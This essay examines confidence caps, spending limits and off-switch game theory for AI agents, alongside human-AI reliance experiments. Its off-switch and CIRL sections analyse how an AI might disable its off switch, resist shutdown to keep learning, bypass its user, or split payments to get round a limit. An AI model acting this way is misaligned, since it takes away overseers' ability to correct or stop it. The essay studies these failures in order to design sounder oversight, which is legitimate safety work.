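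Checking reports against results should discourage exaggeration, but it takes a lot of data. AWS compares an agent's stated confidence with its past accuracy and doubles the penalty for overconfident failures. Over a window of 50 actions, an agent that reports 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time makes 10 errors on average instead of the expected 5. A rule that flagged 10 or more errors would catch this agent only 56% of the time, and would wrongly flag an agent that really is right 90% of the time in about 2% of cases. Lovén and colleagues show that halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of results needed to detect it.

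### Lost usefulness

The obvious drawback of limiting a system's authority is that it does less. AWS says that giving an agent read-only access leaves most of its value unused. If a check costs £20 and a wrong payment costs £1,000, sending the insurer's best 300 claims to a person costs £6,000 and prevents at most £3,000 of losses. Feng and colleagues note that involving users can also introduce errors the agent would have avoided when the information is too complex for them to follow.

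A narrow limit may defeat its own purpose. Zhang and Zhang accept that a tight, permanent grant will eventually stop an agent from finishing useful work or bring back approval fatigue. Their ceiling therefore has to be wide enough for the work the user expects, but a wider ceiling gives less protection.

Operators can decide beforehand how much legitimate work a cap may block or delay. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* specifies two conditions for real use, both set before testing. Undershoot, where an agent gets fewer permissions than its task needs, had to stay below 10%, and precision, the share of granted permissions that were correct, had to be at least 0.90. An insurer could similarly set a maximum share of good claims that its limits may delay.

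The loss may be smaller in practice than it seems, because many firms wouldn't give an agent full freedom anyway. A post on AWS's public-sector blog says that most agents in production don't start out fully autonomous and many never will be. It describes claims processing as a spectrum from agents that only draft decisions to agents that decide certain types of case alone, and says most systems spend a long time in between. AWS sells software for building such systems, so this is a vendor's impression rather than a survey.

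### Splitting an action into small ones

An agent can get round a limit on single actions by dividing a large action into small ones. With a limit of £1,000, it can't pay £50,000 at once, but it can make 50 payments of £1,000. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to evade the limit, because a customer might submit a claim in pieces or the agent might have learned that small payments go through faster.

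The rolling total slows this down but doesn't prevent it. At £20,000 a day, the system could still pay out the £50,000 in just over two days. The insurer could lower the total to £5,000, but then automatic payments would stop after 25 ordinary claims of £200. It has to set the total high enough for a normal day's business, and wrong payments can use up all of it. A separate limit for each customer would catch a single claim split into pieces while letting ordinary claims through, but it would miss fraud spread across many customers.

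Amounts of money can be added together, but an agent's other effects may not add up this way. An agent might have separate permissions to read customer files and to send emails, and neither action is necessarily serious alone. Together they let it send a customer's medical records to a stranger. Zhang and Zhang say their proof doesn't cover information passing between effects that the user has allowed separately. A cap on each action, or on their sum, wouldn't prevent this either, so the designers would have to forbid the combination.

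## The case for building the uncertainty into the machine

An agent that gains by getting past an external restraint, such as a spending limit, may find a way to do it. Some researchers would rather design a machine that achieves its own goal better by asking people. They argue that if a machine tries to give people what they want but isn't sure what that is, it has a reason to let them decide. The probability that matters is then the one the machine acts on, even if the screen shows a different one.

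### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this argument into a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot can take a particular action without asking, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. If it defers, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

The action is worth U to the human, and switching the robot off is worth zero. She knows U, but she can't write down her preferences fully enough for the robot to calculate it. The robot chooses what it expects to be best for her, based on its estimate of how likely each value of U is.

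If she always decides correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth the average of max(U, 0). A robot that doesn't ask can only act if the action looks good on average and switch itself off if it doesn't. The value of deferring is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

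Suppose an action is worth +10 if the human wants it and −20 if she doesn't. If a robot is 90% sure she wants it, the expected value of acting is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the robot asks her first, it gets 10 in the 90% of cases where she approves and 0 in the rest, for an average of 9. At 99% certainty, acting is worth 9.7 and asking 9.9. The robot still gains by asking, but the gain has fallen from 2 to 0.2.

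A machine that is certain of a fixed goal has an incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. An uncertain robot has a reason to leave the switch working only if the human's decision depends on U, because it would learn nothing from a switch that went off at random.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. When the robot is 90% sure the action is good, deferring is worth 8.45, more than the 7 from acting. When it is 99% sure, deferring is worth 9.395, less than the 9.7 from acting, so the robot acts alone.

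Over 1,000 proposals at 99%, she stops 9.5 of the ten bad ones, which saves 190, but she also stops 49.5 of the 990 good ones, which loses 495. The last column of the table shows how often she can be wrong before the robot does better by acting alone.

| Robot's belief that she wants it | Acting | Deferring, no human errors | Deferring, 5% errors | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
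| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8.45 | 18.2% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.975 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.395 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 9.4895 | 0.2% |

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the game to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error. If p is the robot's belief that she wants the action, G is what a good action gains, L is what a bad one loses, and e is her error rate, their result implies that deferring beats acting alone when

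(1 − p)(1 − e)L > p e G.

The left side is the average loss she prevents by stopping bad actions, and the right side is the average gain she loses by stopping good ones. With an error rate of 5% and the values above, the inequality holds as long as the robot's belief is below 97.4%. If its belief is below about 9.5%, it does even better by switching itself off.

The limit can be tighter than this. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant that is 90% sure its user would like an expensive hotel. It considers every value between −10 and 90 equally likely for what the booking is worth to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, booking without asking is better on average.

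Only one of her two kinds of mistake, rejecting good proposals, pushes the robot towards acting alone. If she approves everything without reading it, as a tired reviewer might, deferring to her and acting alone lead to the same result. The robot then has no reason to avoid her, but it has no reason to consult her either, so it would stop asking if doing so had even a small drawback.

Sometimes a machine should bypass people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the machine has to judge correctly that the person is less reliable than it is, and an overconfident machine will reach that conclusion too often.

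### Capping the belief instead of the display

A cap on displayed confidence doesn't change the robot's calculation. If the robot is 99% sure and the screen shows 90%, it still compares 9.7 for acting alone with 9.395 for deferring, so it acts alone. To affect its choice, designers would have to cap the belief it acts on. If that belief is capped at 90%, it compares 7 with 8.45 and defers.

A display cap can affect the robot's choice indirectly if it changes how the human answers. Suppose the robot is 97% sure its proposal is good, so that acting is worth 9.1 and deferring to a human with a 5% error rate is worth 9.185. If the lower displayed number makes the human reject 8% of good proposals instead of 5%, the value of deferring falls to 8.894. A robot that factors this in will act alone, so a display cap meant to encourage caution could reduce deference.

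The belief cap can make the robot's decisions worse, because it has the robot act on a probability that its evidence contradicts. Each deferral loses 0.305 on average if 99% was accurate, but gains 1.45 if the robot was overconfident and the true figure was 90%. The cap therefore helps on average if there is more than about a 17% chance that the robot is overconfident by that much. But a robot that took this chance into account would have a belief below 97.4% and would defer without a cap. In this example, an accurate estimate of the robot's own reliability provides the same benefit as a cap, without the false belief.

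Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied something close to a belief cap. In their model, a designer can make a robot treat its evidence about a customer's preferences as less reliable than it is. This gives the robot a stronger incentive to defer, but the customer gets the most value when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence. A mismatch reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that overconfidence makes a machine hard to correct, while too little confidence makes it ineffective.

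A single cap also suits some decisions much better than others. If the loss from a bad action is only 1 instead of 20, a robot capped at 90% still acts alone, and the cap would have to be below about 65% to make it defer. If the loss is 200, the robot defers at any belief between about 51% and 99.7%, and switches itself off below that range. It would therefore defer at 99% without a cap, so a 90% cap adds nothing while the human is there to answer. When she isn't there, the cap does harm, because a robot that is rightly 99% sure would expect 7.9 from acting, but with its belief capped at 90% it expects −11 and does nothing.

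These examples assume that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows whether it is legacy or modern. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each.

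| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. The assistant therefore has an incentive to bypass the user even though she never makes a mistake.

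If the assistant couldn't tell the two kinds of code apart, always asking would again be the best policy. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some games a machine defers less when it knows less, so designers can't assume that taking information away will make it ask more often. Their less informed machine still reasons correctly from the information it has, which makes it somewhat different from a machine with a capped belief.

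Today's AI systems may also have no belief to cap. Neth notes that nothing in their architectures obviously corresponds to a rule for maximising expected value. Designers can clip the confidence a language model states without finding or changing whatever determines its actions.

### Doubt about the wrong thing

The argument for deference assumes that the possibilities the machine considers include the true one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when a programming error breaks that assumption. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider theory behind the Off-Switch Game, a machine learns what a person wants from her actions.

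In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the human knows. In 10% of cases the programmers have got a sign wrong, so the machine calculates the risky action's value as either 2 or +54. Both are better than 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human tells it.

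This leads to the loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's average result can't be positive. Letting her order a shutdown before the harm occurs doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey, because the faulty machine expects to gain by carrying on.

A belief cap wouldn't help either. The machine starts out only 50% sure of her preference, well below any likely cap. Her instructions then make it nearly certain, but limiting that certainty to 90% wouldn't change its choice. The faulty formula, which it treats as certain, rates the risky action higher whichever preference she has.

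Carey compares several ways to make the machine accept a shutdown order.

| Design | Best average result the human can get |
|---|---|
| The machine decides whether to obey | negative |
| The programmers hard-code obedience | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded obedience, but the machine can avoid the situation where she can give the order | negative |
| A large reward for shutting down | zero, because it shuts down even when working properly |
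| The same reward for shutting down as for continuing, and avoiding the switch costs a little | positive |
| The same reward for shutting down as for continuing, and avoiding the switch gains a little | negative |

The last two designs differ only in whether the machine gains or loses a trivial amount by avoiding the switch, so the method is fragile.

One reply is that the machine could test its model before relying on it. Carey describes a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the machine obeys all instructions for a trial period and checks whether its model would have predicted them. If the predictions are poor, it defers from then on. The test catches some errors, but Carey gives a case it misses. Suppose a bug makes the machine treat a good action and a bad one as the same. The machine predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action every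 time.

Carey proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious mistakes. The machine must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey thinks this design is feasible within CIRL, but the guarantee would come from both the module and the machine's uncertainty.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a different objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. If a machine defers to people because they know something it doesn't, it could learn what they know and stop deferring. A machine that expects to learn it later also has a reason to resist being switched off now.

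Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer reaches for the off switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two theories is right. Letting people take over might be better than guessing, but the AI could do better still by refusing to switch off, finding out which theory is right, and acting on it. If people want something that isn't on its list, it will now pursue the wrong goal with more confidence.

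The same incentive appears in the earlier example. At 90% belief, deferring to a human with a 5% error rate is worth 8.45. If the machine could study her preferences and be wrong only 1% of the time, acting on what it found would be worth 8.89. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of other sources as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a human whose decisions are informative.

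In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave reach a similar result by letting the game run for 100 rounds. The human rejects the machine's first proposal and tells it to shut down. The machine concludes that the proposal was bad, but it stays on because it has 99 more rounds to find a better one. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this problem because she can then reject a proposal without ending the game. They also point out that the disobedient machine usually pauses or looks for more information and is unlikely to take the action she rejected, which is a much milder failure than the one Yudkowsky fears.

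An Alignment Forum post replying to Yudkowsky argues that his example really shows the danger of a bad prior, the probabilities a machine starts with before it sees evidence. The AI in his example assigns zero probability to what people truly want, so no amount of evidence can raise that probability. If it gave the truth some probability and reasoned well, it would resist a shutdown only when the shutdown really was bad for people.

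Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the Off-Switch Game, made a similar reply in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He said a machine should never be certain of something badly wrong, and would be only if its designers had ruled out everything else. He added that if they ruled out the exact truth but allowed something very close to it, people might still get 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

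Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop asking while it is still uncertain, because it stops once it no longer expects more evidence to settle its doubts. He also thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would arrive at goals far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

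Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on the Alignment Forum post that many researchers expect the prior to be bad. They wanted a machine that accepts correction so that they wouldn't have to specify human values perfectly first. If the machine keeps deferring only when its prior is right, making it uncertain doesn't spare them that task. He allows that uncertainty could still be useful if machines remain far from having learned all they can. Neth similarly argues that once a machine allows for misleading human answers, whether it defers depends on its prior, which may be as hard to specify as the values themselves.

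### Whether a fixed floor of doubt helps

A belief cap would keep the machine from ever being more than 90% sure, however much it learned. This could answer Yudkowsky directly, since the machine would go on comparing 7 with 8.45 and asking the human, but only if it thinks the human's answer can tell it something its own evidence can't.

Suppose nothing could reduce the machine's doubt, including her answer. The action would then be worth 7 whether she approved it or not. If she approved 90% of proposals, asking would be worth only 6.3, because she would block a tenth of the actions even though they were still worth 7, so the machine would act without asking. Yudkowsky makes the general point that when no observation can resolve a machine's doubt, it averages over the possibilities and behaves as if it had a fixed goal.

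The machine's doubt therefore has to respond only to her answer, which is difficult if the machine can predict that answer. If she wants 90% of proposals and makes errors 5% of the time, she will approve 86% of them. If the machine has instead seen her approve about 94%, that record implies she wanted 99%, and the machine can stay at 90% confidence only by ignoring the record. The designers would have to cap its predictions about people as well as its belief about the action.

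They could instead make the machine believe that she never makes mistakes, which would also keep it deferring to her. Neth warns against giving an AI a false model of people, because it needs an accurate one for many real tasks. Freedman and Gleave add that if she approved a subtly harmful plan by mistake, the machine would draw the wrong conclusions about what she wants.

A machine can also remain uncertain without a cap. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling" that arises when a person's best action is the same for two different goals. Because that action doesn't reveal which goal she has, the machine's belief in the true one stays below 100% even if she never makes a mistake. The paper treats this as a fault that can make a machine harder to correct, rather than a safeguard.

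A fixed minimum level of uncertainty can help when the machine's set of possibilities includes the right one, the machine assigns too much probability to one of them, and it can ask someone reasonably reliable. It does little about Carey's sign error or the paperclip example, because there the truth isn't among the possibilities. Reserving 10% of the probability for red paperclips or yellow staples doesn't add the possibility that people might want neither, so the designers still have to decide what the machine should be uncertain about.

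Other researchers try to make machines defer to people without relying on the machine's doubt. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference above the machine's task, so that success at the task can't outweigh it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this method doesn't require the machine to be uncertain about people's preferences. A machine built this way could be 99% sure, report 99% and still wait for an answer. But its designers would have to succeed in giving it those priorities, and Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, warns that an AI with a partly learned goal will often have a reason to resist the rest of its training.

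## Does a lower displayed number change what people do?

Showing people a lower number changes what they do, at least at first. In the experiments so far, it has mostly made them reject the system's answers more often, including the right ones. It is much less clear whether it makes them check the answers, because few researchers have given participants anything to check.

### A ten-point understatement

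In the most direct test, 126 people looked at photos and guessed whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered once alone and again after seeing an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but the researchers showed three groups of 42 people different confidence scores, averaging 60%, 70% or 80%. Single scores were up to 15 points above or below the average. Participants did ten practice photos and then 30 more, and never learned during the task whether an answer was right.

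| Average displayed confidence | Switched to the AI's answer | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

The switching rate presumably covers only the photos on which the person and the AI first disagreed. Lowering the scores by ten points cut it by 16.5 points, so people do respond to the number. But they also lost nearly half the benefit of the advice, because they ignored more of the AI's correct answers. Overstated scores did about as much harm, because people accepted more of its wrong answers. People working alone got 65.1% of these photos right on average. If every group started near that level, they finished at about 77% with accurate scores and 72% with lowered or overstated scores, which is hardly better than the AI alone.

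Few people noticed the understatement. After the practice photos, the researchers asked participants whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 28.6% of the group with understated scores correctly said it was underconfident, less than random guessing would give. Participants also rated their trust in the AI's predictions from 1 to 7, and the averages were 4.99, 5.17 and 5.22, a difference well within chance. From the survey alone, a researcher would have concluded that the displayed number made no difference.

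The experiment shifted the whole range of scores, whereas a cap changes only the scores above it. The AI's accurate confidence scores ranged from 55% to 85%, so a 90% cap would not have changed any of them.

The shift also happened to cross people's own accuracy, since an average of 60% is below the 65.1% they managed alone and 70% is above it. Anyone who compared the AI's chance of being right with their own would therefore have had a reason to switch between their own answer and the AI's. Lowering 99% to 90% would give that reason to a claims reviewer who is right 95% of the time, but not to one who is right 85% of the time. It may still take the displayed number below her cut-off for opening a file, which was 98% when a check cost £20. A cap could therefore have a much smaller or much larger effect than the shift in this experiment.

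The participants also had only the photo to go on, so when they had doubts, all they could do was keep their own answer. Because the experiment tested doubt only in people who couldn't investigate further, it shows the harm doubt can do in that situation but not how much it would help people who could open a file.

### When people know the number is too low

If a cap only relabels the score, people who know about it should correct for it. A second experiment, with another 126 people, tested this. In the first, nobody told the participants that the scores were wrong, and they had no way to find out.

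This time, participants first read a page that told them whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. It explained that an underconfident AI might state 70% confidence but be right 90% of the time. They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm they understood. They then got feedback after each of the ten practice photos, and at the end they learned how accurate they and the AI had been. The remaining 30 photos came without feedback, as before.

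Now 76.2% of the group with understated scores recognised the problem. The group as a whole still switched to the AI's answer less often than people who saw accurate scores (44.9% of the time, compared with 58.8%) and gained less accuracy from the advice (7.0 points, compared with 12.5). If they had also corrected for the understatement, the switching rates should have been about the same. Neither their switching rate nor their accuracy gain differed significantly from the result for understated scores in the first experiment. They also trusted the AI's predictions less than the group with accurate scores did, although the predictions were equally good.

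This is evidence against the relabelling prediction, or at least against the claim that explaining a cap would quickly undo its effect. People seem to have thought less of the AI because of the misleading score instead of correcting for it. The researchers suggest that people judge an AI somewhat as they judge a colleague, and may take a lack of confidence for a lack of skill.

However, the disclosure told people the direction of the error but not its size, and its example used a 20-point gap, twice the real one. People could find the real gap only by noticing that the AI got seven practice photos right when its scores implied six. The page also described the AI as having a fault, whereas a note such as "we never show more than 90%" describes a company rule, which gives people less reason to think badly of the system. No one seems to have compared the two explanations.

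Participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment did learn to correct for understated scores, but they had feedback on 50 trials instead of ten, and they too did poorly at first. People whose AI overstated its confidence learned just as well. At first they accepted 62% of its wrong answers, but in the last ten trials they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones.

Participants had much more trouble when the scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% of people were still below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. A cap never reverses the order of the scores, so reviewers would have the easier learning task. The two sets of experiments suggest that people learn to correct for a low score by seeing enough results, and that a general warning is a poor substitute.

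### Doubt about the wrong answers

A capped score casts the same doubt on all of the system's highest-scoring answers, right or wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows how much it matters which answers people are led to doubt. In the study, 210 people read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place. Participants judged whether the AI had picked the right piece and said whether they would accept the move or step in, for example by undoing it or asking the AI to explain.

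Three of the groups saw the same description of the piece the AI had chosen. The first group saw only that. For the second, the researchers used their knowledge of the answers to add an expression of uncertainty to about half of the wrong moves. For the third, they added it whenever the AI's measured uncertainty was high. On these moves that measure was no better than chance at identifying errors, so the third group's hedges were placed more or less at random.

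| Where the hedges appeared | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| where the AI's measured uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |

Well-aimed hedges led people to reject many wrong moves but few correct ones. The AI's own hedges reduced acceptance of correct moves by 18.5 points, but of wrong moves by only 6.9.

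A cap resembles the badly aimed hedges more than the well-aimed ones. In the insurer's example, clipping puts 90% on 567 correct recommendations and 33 wrong ones. If the reviewer's acceptance fell by the same amounts as in the puzzle study, she would stop accepting about 105 correct recommendations and two wrong ones. If she opened the file each time, the checks would save about £2,280, slightly more than their cost of about £2,140. If she refused the claims instead, about 105 customers would lose money they were owed. These estimates are rough because the drops in acceptance come from a task in which most of the AI's moves were wrong, but they show that the cap's effect depends heavily on whether a doubtful reviewer checks a claim or refuses it.

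Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a similar trade-off using verbal labels (highly, moderately or slightly confident) instead of percentages. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. In eight puzzles the AI's stated confidence was high when it was right and low when it was wrong, and in seven this was reversed. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points on the first group but by only 2 on the second.

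The study also measured how often people rejected correct advice after a wrong first answer, using an index where 1 means they rejected it as often as they accepted it. The index was 0.53 when the AI expressed high confidence and 5.96 when it expressed low confidence. A similar index for following wrong advice fell from 0.46 to 0.14. Low confidence therefore protected people from the AI's mistakes, but it also made them reject most of the advice that would have helped them. A displayed 90% is a much weaker warning than "slightly confident", so both effects would probably be smaller with a cap.

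### When a higher number helps

If people use good advice too little, a designer might want to raise the displayed confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly accurate. The researchers built a statistical model of how people respond to advice and used it to find the confidence scores that should lead to the most accurate final answers. The best formula displayed fairly high confidence for even the least certain advice, in effect setting a floor on confidence rather than a cap.

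They then recruited 50 new people for each task and showed each person either the original scores or the inflated ones. The inflated scores improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks, with the largest gains on paintings and cities. In a repeat with British participants, accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities.

This seems to contradict the experiment with city photos, where overstated confidence did harm. The AI in that experiment was right 70% of the time, only slightly more often than people alone. Vodrahalli and colleagues' advice was better, which probably explains the difference. It was right 90% of the time on paintings, where people alone managed 64%, and 87% of the time on cities, where they managed 71%. In an earlier round with the original scores, people reached only 75.5% on paintings, although they could have reached 90% by always copying the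 advice, so anything that made them copy it more was likely to help. In the researchers' simulations, inflating the scores raised accuracy by 0.7 points when the advice was 75% accurate and by 3.1 points when it was 85% accurate.

This is a problem for supporters of a cap, who have very accurate systems in mind, because people lose more by rejecting advice from a better system. A cap makes sense for such a system only if people already follow it too readily, as the flight simulation and mammogram experiments suggest they often do. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants didn't follow advice readily enough. An insurer would need to find out which of these problems its reviewers have before raising or lowering the scores.

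The study didn't look at whether people adapt over time, and participants got no feedback that could have taught them the scores were inflated. The researchers acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use.

Nizri and colleagues, who adjusted displayed probabilities to offset the way people perceive them, also compared a neural network's raw and calibrated probabilities. The raw probabilities were off by about 9 points on average for rain and 6 for loans, and calibration reduced both errors to less than 1 point. But people's decisions followed the calibrated forecasts about as closely as the raw ones.

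The measure the researchers used would miss the main effect of a lower number, so this result doesn't show that errors of this size are harmless. For each participant, they calculated the correlation between the forecasts and how likely the person was to cancel an outdoor activity or approve a loan. If lower forecasts made someone equally less willing to act in every case, that correlation would stay the same. A cap study therefore needs to count how often people act, as the city-photo experiment did.

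### A good record against a modest score

A reviewer who works with a system for months sees how often it is right, and that may matter more to her than its scores.

In a 2022 study, Rechkemmer and Yin varied the accuracy people were told a model had, the accuracy they observed, and the confidence shown with each prediction. Later papers describe the results slightly differently. According to Nizri and colleagues, the level of confidence had little effect on trust, while stated and observed accuracy had more. Poelitz and colleagues write that stated confidence affected whether people believed a given answer, but that observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. The two accounts are compatible if a confidence score mainly affects how people judge a single answer, while the system's record determines how much they rely on it overall.

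Players in one trivia tournament judged AI systems by their records when something was at stake. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes the tournament, in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents built by outside entrants. In one part of the game, an agent could answer for its team without asking, and a wrong answer could cost points. The human players could mute an agent for the rest of the game, and its recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they did. One team asked to mute an agent immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ.

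Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, but 73% of the muting decisions came after the best moment. People therefore learn from a system's record, but often only after they have lost something by relying on it.

The tournament didn't vary the agents' displayed confidence, so it can't show how much weight the players would have given a lower score. But if people give more weight to a system's record than to its score, a cap should matter most in a reviewer's first weeks, before she has a record to judge by. A fixed cap wouldn't warn her if the system later got worse, because the screen would still show 90%. That could matter because a long run of good results would make her slow to notice the decline, and the score could be her only other warning.

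### The effect on people's own confidence

A displayed score can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preregistered experiment from November 2026, is the best evidence that a modest score can help in this way. In the experiment, 300 novices learned to judge the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images and learned the true answer after each one. They then judged another 100, and after each one saw the output of an AI that they knew to be about 94% accurate. Finally, they judged more images alone, without feedback.

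Each of three groups of 100 people saw the same AI's output in a different form. The first saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious because the researchers had trained it to imitate human judgements. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, which matched the AI's real accuracy and so were usually close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

At the start, people in every group were far too sure of themselves. They got about 70% of the images right, yet almost half of the probabilities they gave were at most 10% or at least 90%. Calibration error is the average squared gap between people's stated probabilities and how often they were right. It fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, roughly like a typical gap shrinking from 25 percentage points to 20, and hardly changed in the other groups.

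Accuracy at recognising the cells rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups, with no evidence of a difference between them. People who saw the cautious display didn't learn which cells deserved more doubt. They seem to have learned only to sound less certain in general, which happened to suit novices who had been too certain before.

This result supports showing a lower number for teaching, but it is little evidence for a cap, because the cautious probabilities weren't clipped and varied a good deal from image to image. Limiting the recalibrated probabilities to between 10% and 90% would have given more than 80% of the images a probability of exactly 10% or 90%. The experiment also measured what people did after the AI was removed, not whether they relied on it properly while they had it. The paper points out that the best display for learning may be the worst for making decisions together,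 and warns against secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. It recommends keeping the accurate probability available and being open about any altered one.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found, in *As Confidence Aligns*, that people's confidence moved towards the AI's, but here the change was mostly harmful. The 270 participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again, making 40 predictions each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards that level while they worked with the AI, and some of the change remained when they worked alone again. Confidence shifted even when participants only watched the AI make decisions.

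Participants' accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout. Of the 270, 201 were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward its confidence level made them more overconfident. Before working with the AI, more confident people were slightly more accurate, but afterwards that link disappeared. Telling people after each question whether they were right weakened the shift toward the AI's confidence, and in that group the shift was no longer detectable after the AI was removed.

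The AI's average confidence was the same for everyone, and every group saw it, so practice could explain some of the change. But Li and colleagues suggest giving overconfident users an AI that expresses less confidence, which is close to what the white-blood-cell experiment did. If a claims reviewer's confidence drifts towards the number on her screen, a cap at 90% would move it towards 90% instead of 99%. That would be an improvement if she was right 80% of the time when working alone.

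A cap may not reduce reliance if the lower score makes reviewers doubt themselves as well as the system. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted an AI's predictions more readily when they were less sure of themselves.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments tested whether capping an accurate score at a fixed maximum makes people check more. Such an experiment would need an AI that is nearly always right, something for people to check, and enough time for them to learn what the numbers mean.

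The insurer's system would be a suitable model. Participants would process claims with true scores of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99, in the same proportions as before. One group would see the true scores, two would see them capped at 0.90, and two would see them multiplied by 0.9. In each pair, the researchers would tell one group exactly how they had changed the scores and tell the other nothing. A sixth group would see the recommendations without scores, which would show whether high scores cause over-reliance.

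Participants could open any file to find the right answer. To make the choice matter, each check could cost them 7p and each wrong payment £1. Opening a file would then be worthwhile whenever the system's chance of being right was below 93%. With that cut-off, the rival views lead to clearly different predictions of how many files people will open per 1,000.

| Display | If people take the numbers literally | If people know what the numbers mean |
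|---|---|---|
| True scores | 700 | 700 |
| Clipped at 90% | 1,000 | 400 |
| Multiplied by 0.9 | 1,000 | 700 |

If a cap keeps people alert, the groups that don't know about it should keep opening nearly every file. If it only relabels the score, their behaviour should gradually move towards the pattern in the right-hand column, where the groups that know the rule should start. The city-photo experiment suggests a third possibility, that people who know the scores are altered may distrust the system and overrule it without checking. The researchers should therefore count the cases where people overrule the system without checking separately from the cases where they check.

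Participants should get feedback like that in a real office. They would learn the right answer for every file they opened, but for only a random tenth of those they didn't, as in an audit. Ten sessions of 100 claims, spread over several weeks, would give them time to learn and to get bored. In the last two sessions, the system's accuracy on its best claims could fall from 99% to 90% while the scores stayed the same. Supporters of a cap hope it will protect people against this kind of hidden drop, and the test would show whether participants who saw capped scores caught more of the new errors.

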